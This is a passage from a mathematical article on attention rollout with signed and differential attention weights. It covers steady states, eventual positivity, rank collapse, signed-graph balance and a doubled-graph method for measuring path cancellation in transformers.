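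Smaller row sums shift this mixture towards low-order terms. If every row of A sums to s in each of L layers, the rollout built from I + A has an average order of Ls/(1 + s). For 24 layers, that is 12 when s is 1 and 2.2 when s is 0.1. Normalising each layer's rows to sum to one before adding the identity would therefore restore the weight of the high-order terms, where sinks are strongest.

A large weight on a sink can also represent a real contribution. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of sink in vision transformers. Some have value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, so attending to them does almost nothing. Others have value vectors of normal length and add the same information to many tokens. Adding gates, which let a head reduce its output directly, removed the sinks that do almost nothing but increased the number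 that share information. Models that can lower their row sums may therefore still have sinks, and attention weights alone can't show which kind they are. Applying Kim and Park's value-length correction to each weight before the rollout would shrink the scores of sinks that do almost nothing and preserve the scores of those that share information.

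## What negative weights do to steady states and to convergence with depth

Rescaling can repair rows with the wrong sums, but it cannot remove a mixture of signs within a row. Take a differential head with two tokens and λ = 0.8:

A₁ = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.1, 0.9]]

A₂ = [[0.1, 0.9], [0.9, 0.1]]

A = A₁ − 0.8A₂ = [[0.82, −0.62], [−0.62, 0.82]]

Both softmax maps are ordinary Markov chains. Each row of A sums to 0.2, so the column (1, 1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.2. The column (1, −1) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.82 + 0.62 = 1.44. If the tokens hold the values 5 and 3, the outputs are 2.24 and −0.64. The average falls from 4 to 0.8, while the gap grows from 2 to 2.88.

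According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), repeated softmax mixing can bring representations closer together but never drive them apart.

### Where the Perron–Frobenius argument needs non-negative weights

Dividing A by 0.2 gives W = [[4.1, −3.1], [−3.1, 4.1]], whose rows sum to one and whose eigenvalues are 1 and 7.2. For a row-stochastic matrix, the argument for a steady state has four steps:

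1. *One is an eigenvalue.* The argument for this, and for a row vector v with vW = v, uses only the row sums, so it survives.
2. *No eigenvalue is larger than one in size.* Suppose Wx = μx, and let x_i be the largest entry of x in absolute value. Then |μ||x_i| ≤ Σ_j |W_ij||x_j| ≤ |x_i| Σ_j |W_ij|. If the weights are non-negative, the last sum is the row sum, so |μ| ≤ 1. In the example the absolute weights sum to 7.2, and 7.2 is an eigenvalue.
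3. *The fixed vector does not mix signs.* If W is non-negative, vW = v implies |v_j| ≤ Σ_i |v_i| W_ij for every j. Both sides have the same total over j, so all the inequalities are equalities and |v| is a fixed vector too. In a connected graph there is only one fixed vector up to scale, so v has a single sign. The inequality can fail if W has negative entries.
4. *Repeated steps converge.* In a connected graph without fixed cycles, every other eigenvalue is strictly smaller than one in size, so its contribution dies out. Without step 2, nothing ensures this.

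The following matrices all have rows that sum to one, but each fails differently:

| Matrix | Eigenvalues | Fixed row vector | Repeated steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| [[4.1, −3.1], [−3.1, 4.1]] | 7.2 and 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | Diverge |
| [[−3.1, 4.1], [4.1, −3.1]] | −7.2 and 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | Diverge, with signs flipping at every step |
| [[0.1, 3.6, −2.7], [−2.7, 0.1, 3.6], [3.6, −2.7, 0.1]] | A complex pair of size 5.5, and 1 | (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | Diverge, with a rotating ranking |
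| [[0.5, 0.5], [−0.2, 1.2]] | 1 and 0.7 | (−0.67, 1.67) | Converge to the fixed vector |
| [[−1, 1, 1], [−2, 2, 1], [−2, 1, 2]] | 1, three times | Any vector that sums to zero | Grow in proportion to the number of steps |

Repeated steps with the first matrix, W, move away from its fixed vector (0.5, 0.5), even though that vector looks like an ordinary steady state. Starting from (1, 0), they give (4.1, −3.1) and then (26.4, −25.4). Even a starting error of 10⁻¹⁶ in the direction (1, −1) would exceed 1 after 19 steps. Software that solves vW = v returns (0.5, 0.5) without a warning, while software that computes the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue returns (1, −1).

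Swapping the two softmax maps gives the second matrix. *Simplifying the Theory on Over-Smoothing* (Roth, 2024) proves that repeated multiplication approaches the dominant eigenvector, with a sign that alternates when the dominant eigenvalue is negative. Rescaling the vector after each step stops the growth but not the alternation.

The third matrix comes from three tokens arranged in a circle, again with λ = 0.8. One softmax map gives most weight to the next token, and the other gives most weight to the previous token. The matrix has complex eigenvalues, which rotate the pattern of scores by about 94 degrees per step, so the top-ranked token depends on the number of steps.

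The fourth matrix is easier to misread because the iteration converges normally. Its result sums to one but includes an entry of −0.67, which can't be a share of attention or a probability. The last matrix comes from *A Perron Theorem for Matrices with Negative Entries* (Labbé and Labbé, 2015). None of its eigenvalues exceeds one in absolute value, yet the first row of its hundredth power is (−199, 100, 100), so checking the sizes of the eigenvalues is not enough to rule out growth with depth.

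### Eventually positive matrices

Some matrices with negative entries still satisfy all the conclusions of the Perron–Frobenius theorem. *Matrix Roots of Imprimitive Irreducible Nonnegative Matrices* (McDonald and Paparella, 2014) defines a matrix as having the strong Perron–Frobenius property if its largest eigenvalue in absolute value is positive, is not repeated, is strictly larger in absolute value than all the others, and has an eigenvector with only positive entries. A matrix is eventually positive, meaning that all its powers from some point onward have only positive entries, exactly when both the matrix and its transpose have this property.

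Labbé and Labbé give the example [[11, 29], [14, −1]], which has a negative entry but whose square, [[527, 290], [140, 407]], is all positive. The matrix [[0.5, 0.5], [1.1, −0.1]] also has this property, and its rows sum to one. Its square is [[0.80, 0.20], [0.44, 0.56]], and its steady state is (0.69, 0.31). Repeated steps converge to that vector, so an analyst can use it as an importance score in the usual way, although intermediate steps may contain negative numbers.

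The condition on the transpose matters because the steady state is a row eigenvector. When all rows sum to one, the column of ones is a positive eigenvector, even for the fourth matrix in the table, whose row eigenvector has mixed signs. Strict dominance also matters. Sootla and Mauroy, in *Operator-Theoretic Characterization of Eventually Monotone Systems* (2015), describe a continuous-time system whose leading real eigenvalue has positive eigenvectors, but a complex pair of eigenvalues decays at the same rate, so the system keeps oscillating and never becomes positive.

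An analyst can test for eventual positivity by computing powers of the matrix, because two consecutive positive powers are sufficient. Labbé and Labbé also give a test for convergence alone, for matrices whose rows sum to one. Repeated steps converge to a unique fixed vector exactly when some power of the matrix has every entry greater than its column's average minus 1/n, where n is the number of tokens. The matrix [[0.5, 0.5], [−0.2, 1.2]] passes at the first power, so it converges, but the test does not determine the signs of the limit.

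A causal mask rules out eventual positivity because the masked entries stay zero in every power of the attention matrix. Under this mask, every walk with softmax attention ends at the first token, but this result does not hold for differential attention. Masking the example and rescaling its rows gives [[1, 0], [−3.1, 4.1]]. The vector (1, 0) is still fixed, but the dominant eigenvalue is the second token's self-weight of 4.1, so a walk that starts at token 2 diverges.

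### Why good layers can have a bad product

Eventual positivity describes the powers of one matrix, whereas rollout multiplies different matrices. Consider these two layers:

W₁ = [[0.6, 1.0, −0.6], [0.1, 0.5, 0.4], [0.1, 0, 0.9]]

W₂ = [[0.5, 0.1, 0.4], [1.0, 0.6, −0.6], [0, 0.1, 0.9]]

W₂ is W₁ with tokens 1 and 2 swapped. Both matrices have the eigenvalues 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and all their powers from the fifth onward have only positive entries. Their steady states are (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4). But if a model alternates between them, the differences between tokens eventually grow by a factor of 1.46 every two layers. Averaging each matrix with the identity, as rollout does, only reduces the factor to 1.08.

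Fontan, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-agent consensus over time-invariant and time-varying signed digraphs via eventual positivity*, study this problem for networks of agents that repeatedly adjust their values towards or away from each other's. Switching between signed networks can make the values diverge even if each network would be stable on its own, which never happens with non-negative networks. They prove that the agents still reach agreement under any switching order if the matrices are all eventually positive in the continuous-time sense and all normal, meaning that each commutes with its transpose. Symmetric matrices are normal, but attention matrices are rarely symmetric. Tests on individual layers therefore can't guarantee that the rollout behaves well, so an analyst should examine the matrix product that the rollout uses.

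### How much random jumps can repair

Random jumps replace W with αW + (1 − α)E, where every entry of E is 1/n. Suppose the rows of W sum to one and its most negative entry is −m. The smallest entry of the blend is then (1 − α)/n − αm, which is positive only if

α < 1/(1 + nm).

For 1,000 tokens and m = 0.01, α must be below 1/11, or about 0.09, well below the usual 0.85. An α of 0.85 would work only if no weight were below about −0.00018. These limits apply to the weights after rescaling, which enlarges those of a differential head. With λ = 0.8, an original weight of −0.002 gives m = 0.01.

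The score is a sum over walks of different lengths, and such a small α gives the longer walks small coefficients. At α = 0.09, the coefficient is 0.91 for the uniform starting distribution, 0.08 for the column averages and less than 0.01 for the two-step weights. Unless the longer walks have very large weights, the Markov-chain analysis gives a ranking close to that of the column averages.

The iteration can still converge with a larger α. When the rows of W sum to one, the eigenvalues of the blend are 1 and α times each of the other eigenvalues of W, so repeated steps converge if those products all have magnitude below one. In the running example, both conditions require α < 1/7.2, or 0.139. They differ for [[0.5, 0.5], [−0.2, 1.2]], which converges to (−0.23, 1.23) at α = 0.85. Checking only for convergence would miss the negative score.

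### The Dobrushin coefficient for signed rows

Negative weights affect the Dobrushin coefficient κ, half the largest L1 distance between two rows, less than they affect the steady state. The spread of Ax (the gap between its largest and smallest entries) is still at most κ(A) times the spread of x, because the proof depends on equal row sums but not on signs. Let r be the difference between two rows, so that Σ r_j x_j is the difference between two entries of Ax. The entries of r add up to zero because the rows have the same sum, so subtracting a constant from every x_j does not change Σ r_j x_j. Subtracting the midpoint of the range of x leaves every entry with an absolute value of at most half the spread. The sum is therefore at most half the L1 length of r times the spread, which is at most κ(A) times the spread.

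The bound for products of matrices also survives, even if the common row sum changes from layer to layer. But κ no longer has to be at most one. For differential attention,

κ(A₁ − λA₂) ≤ κ(A₁) + λκ(A₂) ≤ 1 + λ.

In the example, both softmax maps have a coefficient of 0.8, so the bound is 0.8 + 0.64 = 1.44. The true coefficient is also 1.44, so differences do grow here, although a bound above one doesn't prove that by itself.

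A coefficient below one guarantees that differences between tokens shrink, but what the tokens share may shrink faster. κ(A) < 1 − λ is enough for the rows to become alike relative to their sum. If both softmax maps have the coefficient k, this holds whenever k < (1 − λ)/(1 + λ), which is 0.67 for λ = 0.2 and 0.11 for λ = 0.8. Adding the identity gives the same condition.

The bound fails when row sums differ. The matrix [[0.5, 0.5], [0.1, 0.1]] has κ = 0.4, but it turns the equal values (10, 10) into (10, 2), increasing the spread from 0 to 8. The second version of differential attention has this problem because every token has its own λ. Final normalisation restores equal row sums for non-negative layers. With signed layers, the path totals can cancel to zero, which makes the division fail, or to nearly zero, which produces very large weights.

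As with unnormalised non-negative attention, the coefficient κ can be large even when the rollout has lost detail. In the example, twelve layers of ½(I + A) give a rollout with rows of about (5.44, −5.44) and (−5.44, 5.44). Its κ is 10.9, but each row is almost exactly the other multiplied by −1, so all outputs again have the same pattern of scores, apart from the sign. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions. The rollout's smaller singular value is only 0.0002 times the larger, so the matrix is very nearly rank one.

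### Rank collapse in softmax attention

In rank collapse, the model's own representations become alike, and not just the rows of its rollout. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied networks of softmax attention layers without residual connections or feed-forward layers. They write the token matrix as X = 1xᵀ + R, where 1xᵀ holds the part that all tokens share and R holds the differences. For one layer with a single head, they prove

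‖R′‖ ≤ (4β/√d) ‖R‖³,

where R′ holds the differences after the layer, d is the key dimension and β bounds the sizes of the weight matrices. If the coefficient were 1 and ‖R‖ started at 0.1, it would be at most 10⁻³, 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻²⁷ after one, two and three layers. This is what "doubly exponential" means: the exponent itself grows exponentially with depth.

The proof uses the properties of softmax in three places:

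- *Unit row sums* keep the shared part the same for every token, since P1xᵀ = 1xᵀ for an attention matrix P. Equal row sums would be enough.
- *Insensitivity to shifts* removes every term that changes a whole row of scores equally. The remaining differences between rows of scores are quadratic in R.
- *Positive weights* let Dong and colleagues bound each weight above and below by a multiple of its value when all rows are identical. The rows of P therefore differ by an amount quadratic in R, and multiplying by R makes the result cubic.

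Products of fixed row-stochastic matrices usually converge only exponentially. Pure attention converges faster because each layer computes its weights from the tokens, so as the tokens become more alike, the attention rows do too.

*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) shows that, when the tokens are nearly alike, differences still pass through an unmasked attention layer only at third order if the exponential is replaced by another positive, smooth (analytic) function and each row is then normalised. Later layers therefore affect the output very weakly. With four softmax layers, the last layer's score matrix has no effect on derivatives of the output at zero input below the 55th order.

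These results don't describe a complete transformer. Dong and colleagues tested BERT, Albert and XLNet on short Wikipedia biographies and found rapid collapse without the residual connections, but not with them. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) also notes that full rank collapse occurs only in linear systems. In a test on a few sentences, Kalvakolanu (2026), in *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention*, measured an effective rank of 4.21 at layer 8 of pretrained GPT-2, which is low but still above the rank of one that full collapse would produce.

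### Rank collapse with negative weights

The multi-head version of Dong and colleagues' theorem covers the basic form of differential attention. A differential head is two softmax heads with value matrices V and −λV. The theorem limits only the sizes of these matrices, so the minus sign doesn't affect the result. Adding the two bounds gives a coefficient of at most 4(1 + λ)β/√d. Pure differential attention with one λ per layer therefore also collapses doubly exponentially, provided the differences start small enough.

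This seems to contradict the running example, where differences grow by 44 per cent. The explanation is that a real layer recomputes its matrix from the tokens. Suppose two tokens have the values z and −z, one map uses their products as scores, and the other uses the negatives of those products. With the value map set to the identity, a differential layer turns z into

(1 + λ) z tanh(z²).

At z = 1.05, this layer has exactly the matrices A₁ and A₂ above. Repeating it with λ = 0.8 gives:

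| Attention | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (λ = 0) | 1.05 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.002 |
| Differential | 1.05 | 1.51 | 2.66 | 4.79 | 8.62 |
| Differential | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.06 | 0.0004 |

The tokens move apart above the threshold of about 0.79, and below it they collapse as fast as the theorem predicts. A softmax head whose value map multiplies everything by 1.8 would produce the same values of z, but it would also multiply anything the tokens share by 1.8, whereas the differential head multiplies it by 0.2. Negative weights therefore change how much some components grow relative to others, which is a stronger effect than a change of scale.

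The theorem does not apply to every signed design. In the second version of differential attention, tokens with slightly different vectors have slightly different values of λ, so their copies of the shared part differ in proportion to the original difference. The cubic bound fails because this term is first order. The original design has a single λ per layer, but it normalises each head's output. Dong and colleagues argued that layer normalisation can't prevent collapse, but according to Kalvakolanu, later work showed that attention with layer normalisation can sustain representations of any rank.

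Signed softmax behaves like ordinary softmax near collapse as long as the scores stay away from zero. Almost identical tokens have almost identical scores, so the scores all have the same sign. The signed weights are then exactly the softmax weights if the scores are positive, and the negatives of a softmax row if they are negative. If the common score is close to zero, small differences between tokens can flip individual signs. The rows then no longer sum to 1 or −1, and the cubic bound no longer holds.

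With negative weights, the representations can also become rank one without the tokens becoming equal. Roth distinguishes over-smoothing, in which the tokens become alike (in some graph networks, up to a fixed scale for each node), from rank collapse, in which every feature follows the same pattern across tokens, whatever that pattern is. Repeatedly applying the fixed matrix A from the example causes rank collapse but not over-smoothing, because the tokens in the two camps approach opposite values.

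Roth tested this distinction on randomly initialised graph networks with up to 96 layers, using a social network of 34 people. One of them, GGCN, allows negative attention weights. It did not over-smooth by the two standard measures, but its representations became rank one in all 50 runs. The experiment did not include language models, and the theory assumes that each layer has one mixing matrix and one feature map, with the same mixing matrix in every layer. Subtracting A₂ inside one head still gives one mixing matrix and one feature map, because both attention maps are applied to the same values. A multi-head layer can avoid this form of collapse because heads with different value maps can amplify different patterns.

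### Long contexts and doubly stochastic attention

Long text can also cause rank collapse. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) analyses attention with random weights and mutually orthogonal input tokens. The largest eigenvalue of a softmax matrix is always one, but the others shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of tokens n grows. A single layer then makes the tokens nearly alike if the text is long enough. ReLU and sigmoid attention have a similar gap between their top two eigenvalues because their average weight isn't zero.

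They subtract 1/n from every weight, which produces a signed matrix whose rows sum to zero. They prove that this prevents the collapse with context length in a single layer. Collapse with depth is a separate problem that comes from multiplying many matrices.

They also interpret differential attention as a way to remove the outlying eigenvalue, but the subtraction only reduces it from 1 to 1 − λ, because the all-ones vector remains an eigenvector. For 1,000 tokens and independent softmax maps whose other eigenvalues have sizes up to about 0.032, λ = 0.8 would reduce the outlier to 0.2 and raise the others to at most about 0.041. The ratio of the outlier to the largest of the others would fall from about 32 to about 5. In the first layer, where λ starts at 0.2, the outlier is still 0.8.

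Doubly stochastic attention keeps the weights non-negative but makes both rows and columns sum to one. The Sinkhorn algorithm does this by normalising rows and columns alternately. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026) prove in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis* that pure attention of this kind also loses rank doubly exponentially. Their bound has the same cubic form, but it relies on a linear approximation that is accurate only when the scores are small. In transformers they trained on text and image classification, rank decayed more slowly than with softmax, and residual connections were again essential.

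Slower decay has a drawback for attention-flow analysis. If every column of A sums to one, the uniform vector is a steady state, and for a connected matrix it is the only one. TokenRank and column averages then give every token the same score, regardless of the text. Rollout can still distinguish between inputs at moderate depth, but as its rows converge, they approach the uniform distribution.

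## Treating signed attention as a signed graph

Researchers in opinion dynamics have developed a theory of mixing with negative weights. They model agents who each hold a number as an opinion and repeatedly adjust it in response to the others. In DeGroot's standard model, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of the group's opinions, which amounts to multiplying the vector of opinions by a row-stochastic matrix. Negative weights represent distrust and make the network a signed graph, whose edges are positive or negative.

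A signed graph is structurally balanced if its nodes can be divided into two groups, with positive edges inside each group and negative edges between them. This is equivalent to having no cycle with an odd number of negative edges (Harary's balance theorem). If every pair of nodes has an edge, checking the triangles is enough. For example, two friends with a common enemy form a balanced triangle, but a person and two friends who are enemies of each other do not.

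Whether a directed graph is balanced depends on the cycles it contains when the directions of its edges are ignored. A single pair of tokens can therefore make the graph unbalanced, if token 1 attends to token 2 with a negative weight and token 2 attends to token 1 with a positive one.

### The opposing and repelling rules

Shi, Altafini and Baras (2017), in *Dynamics over Signed Networks*, review two rules for a negative edge. Under the opposing rule, an agent moves towards the negative of its neighbour's value. Under the repelling rule, it moves away from its neighbour's value. For an agent with value x, a neighbour with value y and an edge of strength β, the new value of x is

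- opposing: x + β(−y − x) = (1 − β)x − βy
- repelling: x − β(y − x) = (1 + β)x − βy.

With β = 0.1, agents with values of 5 and 3 move to 4.2 and 2.2 under the opposing rule and to 5.2 and 2.8 under the repelling rule. Both rules give the neighbour a coefficient of −β and differ only in the weight an agent gives itself. As a result, the absolute weights in each row sum to one under the opposing rule, while the signed weights sum to one under the repelling rule. A positive edge of strength α moves an agent towards its neighbour under both rules.

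Claudio Altafini, a control theorist at Linköping University, introduced the opposing rule, and the resulting system is called the Altafini model. Shi and colleagues study a fixed, connected, undirected graph with at least one negative edge, where α + β is less than one divided by the largest number of neighbours any agent has. They prove that every value decays to zero if the graph is unbalanced, and that the camps settle at opposite values, m and −m, if it is balanced. Here m is the first camp's total starting value minus the second's, all divided by the number of agents.

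The repelling rule leads to agreement only if the positive edges alone connect the whole graph. If they do, and α is small enough, there is a critical strength β* below which all agents converge to the average of their starting values and above which the values diverge from almost every starting point.

Three agents show how differently the rules behave. Each pair has an edge, α is 0.3, and the starting values are 6, 3 and 0:

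| Negative edges | Balanced? | Opposing rule (β = 0.1) | Repelling rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | No | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 3 if β is below 0.15; divergence if above |
| 1–3 and 2–3 | Yes: {1, 2} and {3} | 3, 3, −3 | Divergence for any β above 0 |

The lower right result holds for every balanced graph with two camps. Such a graph has no positive edges between the camps, so its positive edges alone can't connect it, and any repulsion makes the values diverge. Balance therefore preserves information under the opposing rule but makes the repelling rule unstable.

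For the repelling model, Shi and colleagues also prove that the update matrix is eventually positive if α is below one divided by the largest number of neighbours and β is below β*. In the unbalanced example with β = 0.1, agent 1's row of the update matrix is (0.8, 0.3, −0.1), but all entries of the matrix's fourth and higher powers are positive.

Both convergence results extend to directed graphs in which every agent can reach every other, with weighted averages in place of plain ones. For the repelling rule, however, the proof guarantees agreement only below a certain repulsion strength, and stronger repulsion might not cause divergence.

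### Which rule each attention design follows

The match between these rules and attention is a derivation from the formulas, not a published result. In signed softmax, the absolute weights in each row sum to one. If token i's weight on itself is not negative, it equals one minus the absolute weights on the other tokens, so

Σ_j A_ij x_j = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} |A_ij| (sign(A_ij) x_j − x_i).

Each negative weight pulls token i towards the negative of token j's value. This is the opposing rule, with a separate strength for each edge.

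The Altafini model has no negative self-weights. *Exponential Convergence of the Discrete-Time Altafini Model* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2018) excludes them because an agent can't compete with itself. Rollout averages the attention matrix with the identity, which makes the diagonal non-negative, but the absolute weights in a row whose self-weight was −0.3 then sum to 0.7 instead of 1.

Differential attention with a single λ other than 1 has rows that sum to 1 − λ. Dividing by this number gives a matrix W whose rows sum to one, so

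Σ_j W_ij x_j = x_i + Σ_{j≠i} W_ij (x_j − x_i).

A negative W_ij moves token i away from token j, which is the repelling rule. For λ below 1, rescaling changes the earlier limit on the negative weights in a row from λ to λ/(1 − λ), which is 0.25 for λ = 0.2 and 4 for λ = 0.8. With the residual connection, the matrix is (I + A)/(2 − λ), and these limits fall to 0.11 and 0.67.

If λ exceeds 1, dividing by 1 − λ reverses every sign, so tokens with positive weights in A repel and those with negative weights attract. Values of λ above 1 can help a model. When Skianis and colleagues kept λ below 1, perplexity rose by 0.32 in a Backpack with four vectors per word, but not in one with sixteen.

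A matrix can fit both the repelling and opposing rules if it can be rescaled. The two-token differential matrix from the previous section, A = [[0.82, −0.62], [−0.62, 0.82]], equals 0.2 times a repelling matrix with β = 3.1, and also 1.44 times an opposing matrix with β = 0.43. Starting from 5 and 3, repeated steps of the repelling matrix diverge, while those of the opposing matrix converge to 1 and −1. The ratio of the two values approaches −1 in both cases, so "divergence" here describes only their scale, not their pattern. But most matrices don't have both a common row sum and a common absolute row sum, and dividing their rows by different numbers would change the pattern too.

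### Flipping the signs of one camp

In a balanced matrix without negative self-weights, changing the sign of every value in one camp removes all the negative weights. Let D be a diagonal matrix with 1 for each token in one camp and −1 for each token in the other. Entry (i, j) of DAD is d_i A_ij d_j. The two factors have the same sign within a camp and opposite signs between camps, so DAD = |A|, the matrix of absolute values. For the two-token example,

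D = [[1, 0], [0, −1]] and DAD = [[0.82, 0.62], [0.62, 0.82]].

Both rows of |A| sum to 1.44, so dividing |A| by 1.44 gives a row-stochastic matrix. Its steady state is (0.5, 0.5). Reversing the second token's sign gives (0.5, −0.5), the dominant pattern of A.

The same step works for a rollout if all its layers have the same camps. Since D² = I, the inner factors cancel:

(DA₂D)(DA₁D) = D(A₂A₁)D.

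The rollout of the absolute values then has the correct sizes, and the camps determine the signs. Balance within each layer isn't enough if the camps change between layers. In a three-agent example from Liu and colleagues, one matrix puts agent 2 alone in a camp, and the next puts agent 3 alone in a camp. Alternating between the two makes every value decay to zero. In the product of the first two steps, agent 3's effect on agent 1 is already 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

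This flip changes the signs of some tokens. The earlier flip negates a whole head and its value map, which leaves the model unchanged but can destroy balance. Negating all three edges of a triangle turns an even number of negative edges into an odd number, and negating a positive self-weight creates a negative cycle of length one. A head can therefore be balanced in one signed-softmax model and unbalanced in an equivalent one, so an analyst should test both A and −A.

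Exact balance is probably rare in either version. According to *Structural balance in complex networks* (2026), real signed networks are almost never perfectly balanced. If each pair of ten tokens had a random sign, the same in both directions, the chance of balance would be 2⁹/2⁴⁵, or about one in 69 billion. The signs of attention weights aren't random, but nothing in the signed designs forces the tokens into two camps.

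### The doubled graph

The doubled graph gives every token a positive and a negative copy so that all weights can be non-negative without requiring balance. A positive weight connects copies with the same sign, and a negative weight connects copies with opposite signs. Liu and colleagues use this construction to analyse the Altafini model and credit the idea to Hendrickx.

Write A = A⁺ − A⁻, where A⁺ holds the positive entries and A⁻ holds the absolute values of the negative ones. The doubled matrix is

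[[A⁺, A⁻], [A⁻, A⁺]].

Suppose the product of the lower layers has blocks P and N, arranged as [[P, N], [N, P]]. Multiplying by the doubled matrix of the next layer gives a matrix of the same form, with blocks

P′ = A⁺P + A⁻N and N′ = A⁺N + A⁻P.

Subtracting and adding these blocks gives

P′ − N′ = (A⁺ − A⁻)(P − N) = A(P − N)

P′ + N′ = (A⁺ + A⁻)(P + N) = |A|(P + N).

For a single layer, P − N = A₁ and P + N = |A₁|. By induction, after L layers,

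P − N = A_L ⋯ A₁ and P + N = |A_L| ⋯ |A₁|.

P_ij is the total weight of the paths from input j to output i that contain an even number of negative edges, and N_ij is the total for paths with an odd number. *Balance in signed networks* (2018) uses the corresponding fact for powers of a single signed matrix.

To include the residual connection, the analyst should split A before adding the identity to A⁺. With a self-weight of −0.3, this keeps a positive path of weight 1 and a negative path of weight 0.3. Adding the identity first would leave a single path of weight 0.7 and hide the cancellation. The difference P − N is the same either way.

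The doubled graph also explains why balance determines the outcome under the opposing rule. Liu and colleagues prove that if every token can reach every other, the doubled graph splits into two separate halves when the original graph is balanced and is connected otherwise. In the unbalanced case, a long walk from either copy of a token visits the positive and negative copies of each input equally often, so the difference between P and N vanishes.

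### Measuring cancellation

Consider two identical layers without residual connections:

A = [[0.5, −0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] and A² = [[0, −0.5], [0.5, 0]].

Two paths connect token 1's input to its output. One stays at token 1 and has weight 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the other passes through token 2 and has weight −0.5 × 0.5 = −0.25. These weights cancel, so token 1's effect on itself is zero in A², the same as if no path existed.

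A cancellation ratio separates these cases. For output i and input j, let

c_ij = 1 − |P_ij − N_ij| / (P_ij + N_ij).

The ratio is 0 if all paths have the same sign and 1 if they cancel completely. If there is no path, it is undefined. For the example:

| Output, input | P | N | Signed score P − N | Total weight P + N | Cancellation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
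| 1, 2 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

For a whole matrix, the analyst can divide the sum over all pairs of |P_ij − N_ij| by that of P_ij + N_ij, which gives 0.5 here.

Network scientists use similar measures. *Are Social Networks Really Balanced?* (2014) compares signed and unsigned counts of closed walks, which begin and end at the same node. *Polarization and multiscale structural balance in signed networks* (2023) calculates a version of this measure for each node. These indices don't suit causal attention, where a walk can never move to a later token and so can return to its starting token only if it never leaves. The indices would therefore depend only on the self-weights, whereas c_ij covers paths between different tokens.

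P and N also give signed scores a usable scale. As the previous section explained, normalising a signed rollout at the end can fail because the path totals may cancel to zero. The totals in the doubled graph can't cancel, so the analyst can use

(P_ij − N_ij) / Σ_m (P_im + N_im).

The absolute scores in each row then sum to at most one. In the two-token differential example, twelve layers of ordinary rollout produced rows of about (5.44, −5.44) and (−5.44, 5.44). The rescaled rows are (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the cancellation ratio is zero because the graph is balanced.

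In deep unbalanced rollouts, positive and negative paths can almost cancel. If 24 layers all have the matrix [[0.5, −0.5], [0.5, 0.5]] and rollout averages each with the identity, each pair of tokens has a total absolute path weight of about 0.5, but more than 99 per cent of it cancels, leaving no signed score larger than 0.004 in size. The ranking of the inputs then depends on small differences between much larger numbers, so a slight error in the recovered weights could change it.

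### A steady state with signs

Random jumps work better on the doubled graph than on the signed matrix. *Effective and Lightweight Representation Learning for Link Sign Prediction* (2024) describes an existing method of this kind, signed random walk with restart. The walker carries a sign, flips it at each negative edge and always restarts as positive. For signed softmax, the doubled matrix is row-stochastic, so the usual α = 0.85 gives a unique steady state with no negative entries. A token's signed score is the probability of its positive copy minus that of its negative copy.

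The jumps must land only on positive copies. If they landed on positive and negative copies equally, the two copies of each token would have the same probability by symmetry, and every signed score would be zero.

For [[0.5, −0.5], [0.5, 0.5]], with jumps divided evenly between the two positive copies, the probabilities are:

| Token | Positive copy | Negative copy | Signed score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
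| 1 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The totals are the ordinary PageRank scores of |A|, which are the same for every token here. In differential attention the absolute row sums vary, so the doubled matrix needs rescaling first. The options are the same as for any non-negative matrix whose rows don't sum to one.

### Where tokens differ from opinions

The identities for P and N are exact for any number of layers, but the convergence theorems describe infinitely many steps and usually assume a fixed graph, whereas attention matrices change with every layer. Liu and colleagues do allow the graph to change at each step, provided that self-weights are positive, non-zero weights never fall below a fixed minimum, and the graphs in every block of a certain length together connect all the agents. Under these conditions, two camps form exponentially fast from almost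 every starting point if and only if, from some point on, the combined graph of each block is balanced with those same camps.

Shi and colleagues call changing graphs extremely challenging under the repelling rule. Even for changing row-stochastic matrices, *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2018) reports only sufficient conditions for convergence.

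Causal masks break the connectivity assumption, since the first token can't read from any other. For example, three tokens with the attention rows (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (−⅓, ⅓, ⅓) form an unbalanced graph, but only token 3's value decays to zero. Token 1 keeps its value, and token 2 converges to that same value. The doubled graph still describes this correctly, because a walk from token 3 is equally likely to end at either copy of token 1.

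Tokens also carry vectors, which Proskurnikov and Tempo allow opinions to be, but attention applies value maps to these vectors as well. In a chain of single heads without residual connections, the output is A₂A₁XV₁V₂ (with each head's output matrix absorbed into V), so the token-mixing matrices still multiply separately from the value maps. With residual connections or several heads, each path has its own product of value maps. Paths with weights of 0.25 and −0.25 then cancel only if those products have the same effect on the token's vector. The cancellation ratio measures cancellation among weights, so the actual contributions may cancel more or less than it indicates.

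### Uses in graph networks and transformers

The closest applications concern graph neural networks, which repeatedly average the features of connected nodes and so tend to over-smooth. *Oversmoothing as Loss of Sign* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) interprets normalisation, edge dropping and residual connections as forms of the repelling rule. This interpretation identifies real negative weights in PairNorm, a normalisation method that subtracts the average over all nodes, but not in the standard residual connection. There, the paper's formula adds βX and then subtracts it, which leaves an ordinary average of each node with its neighbours.

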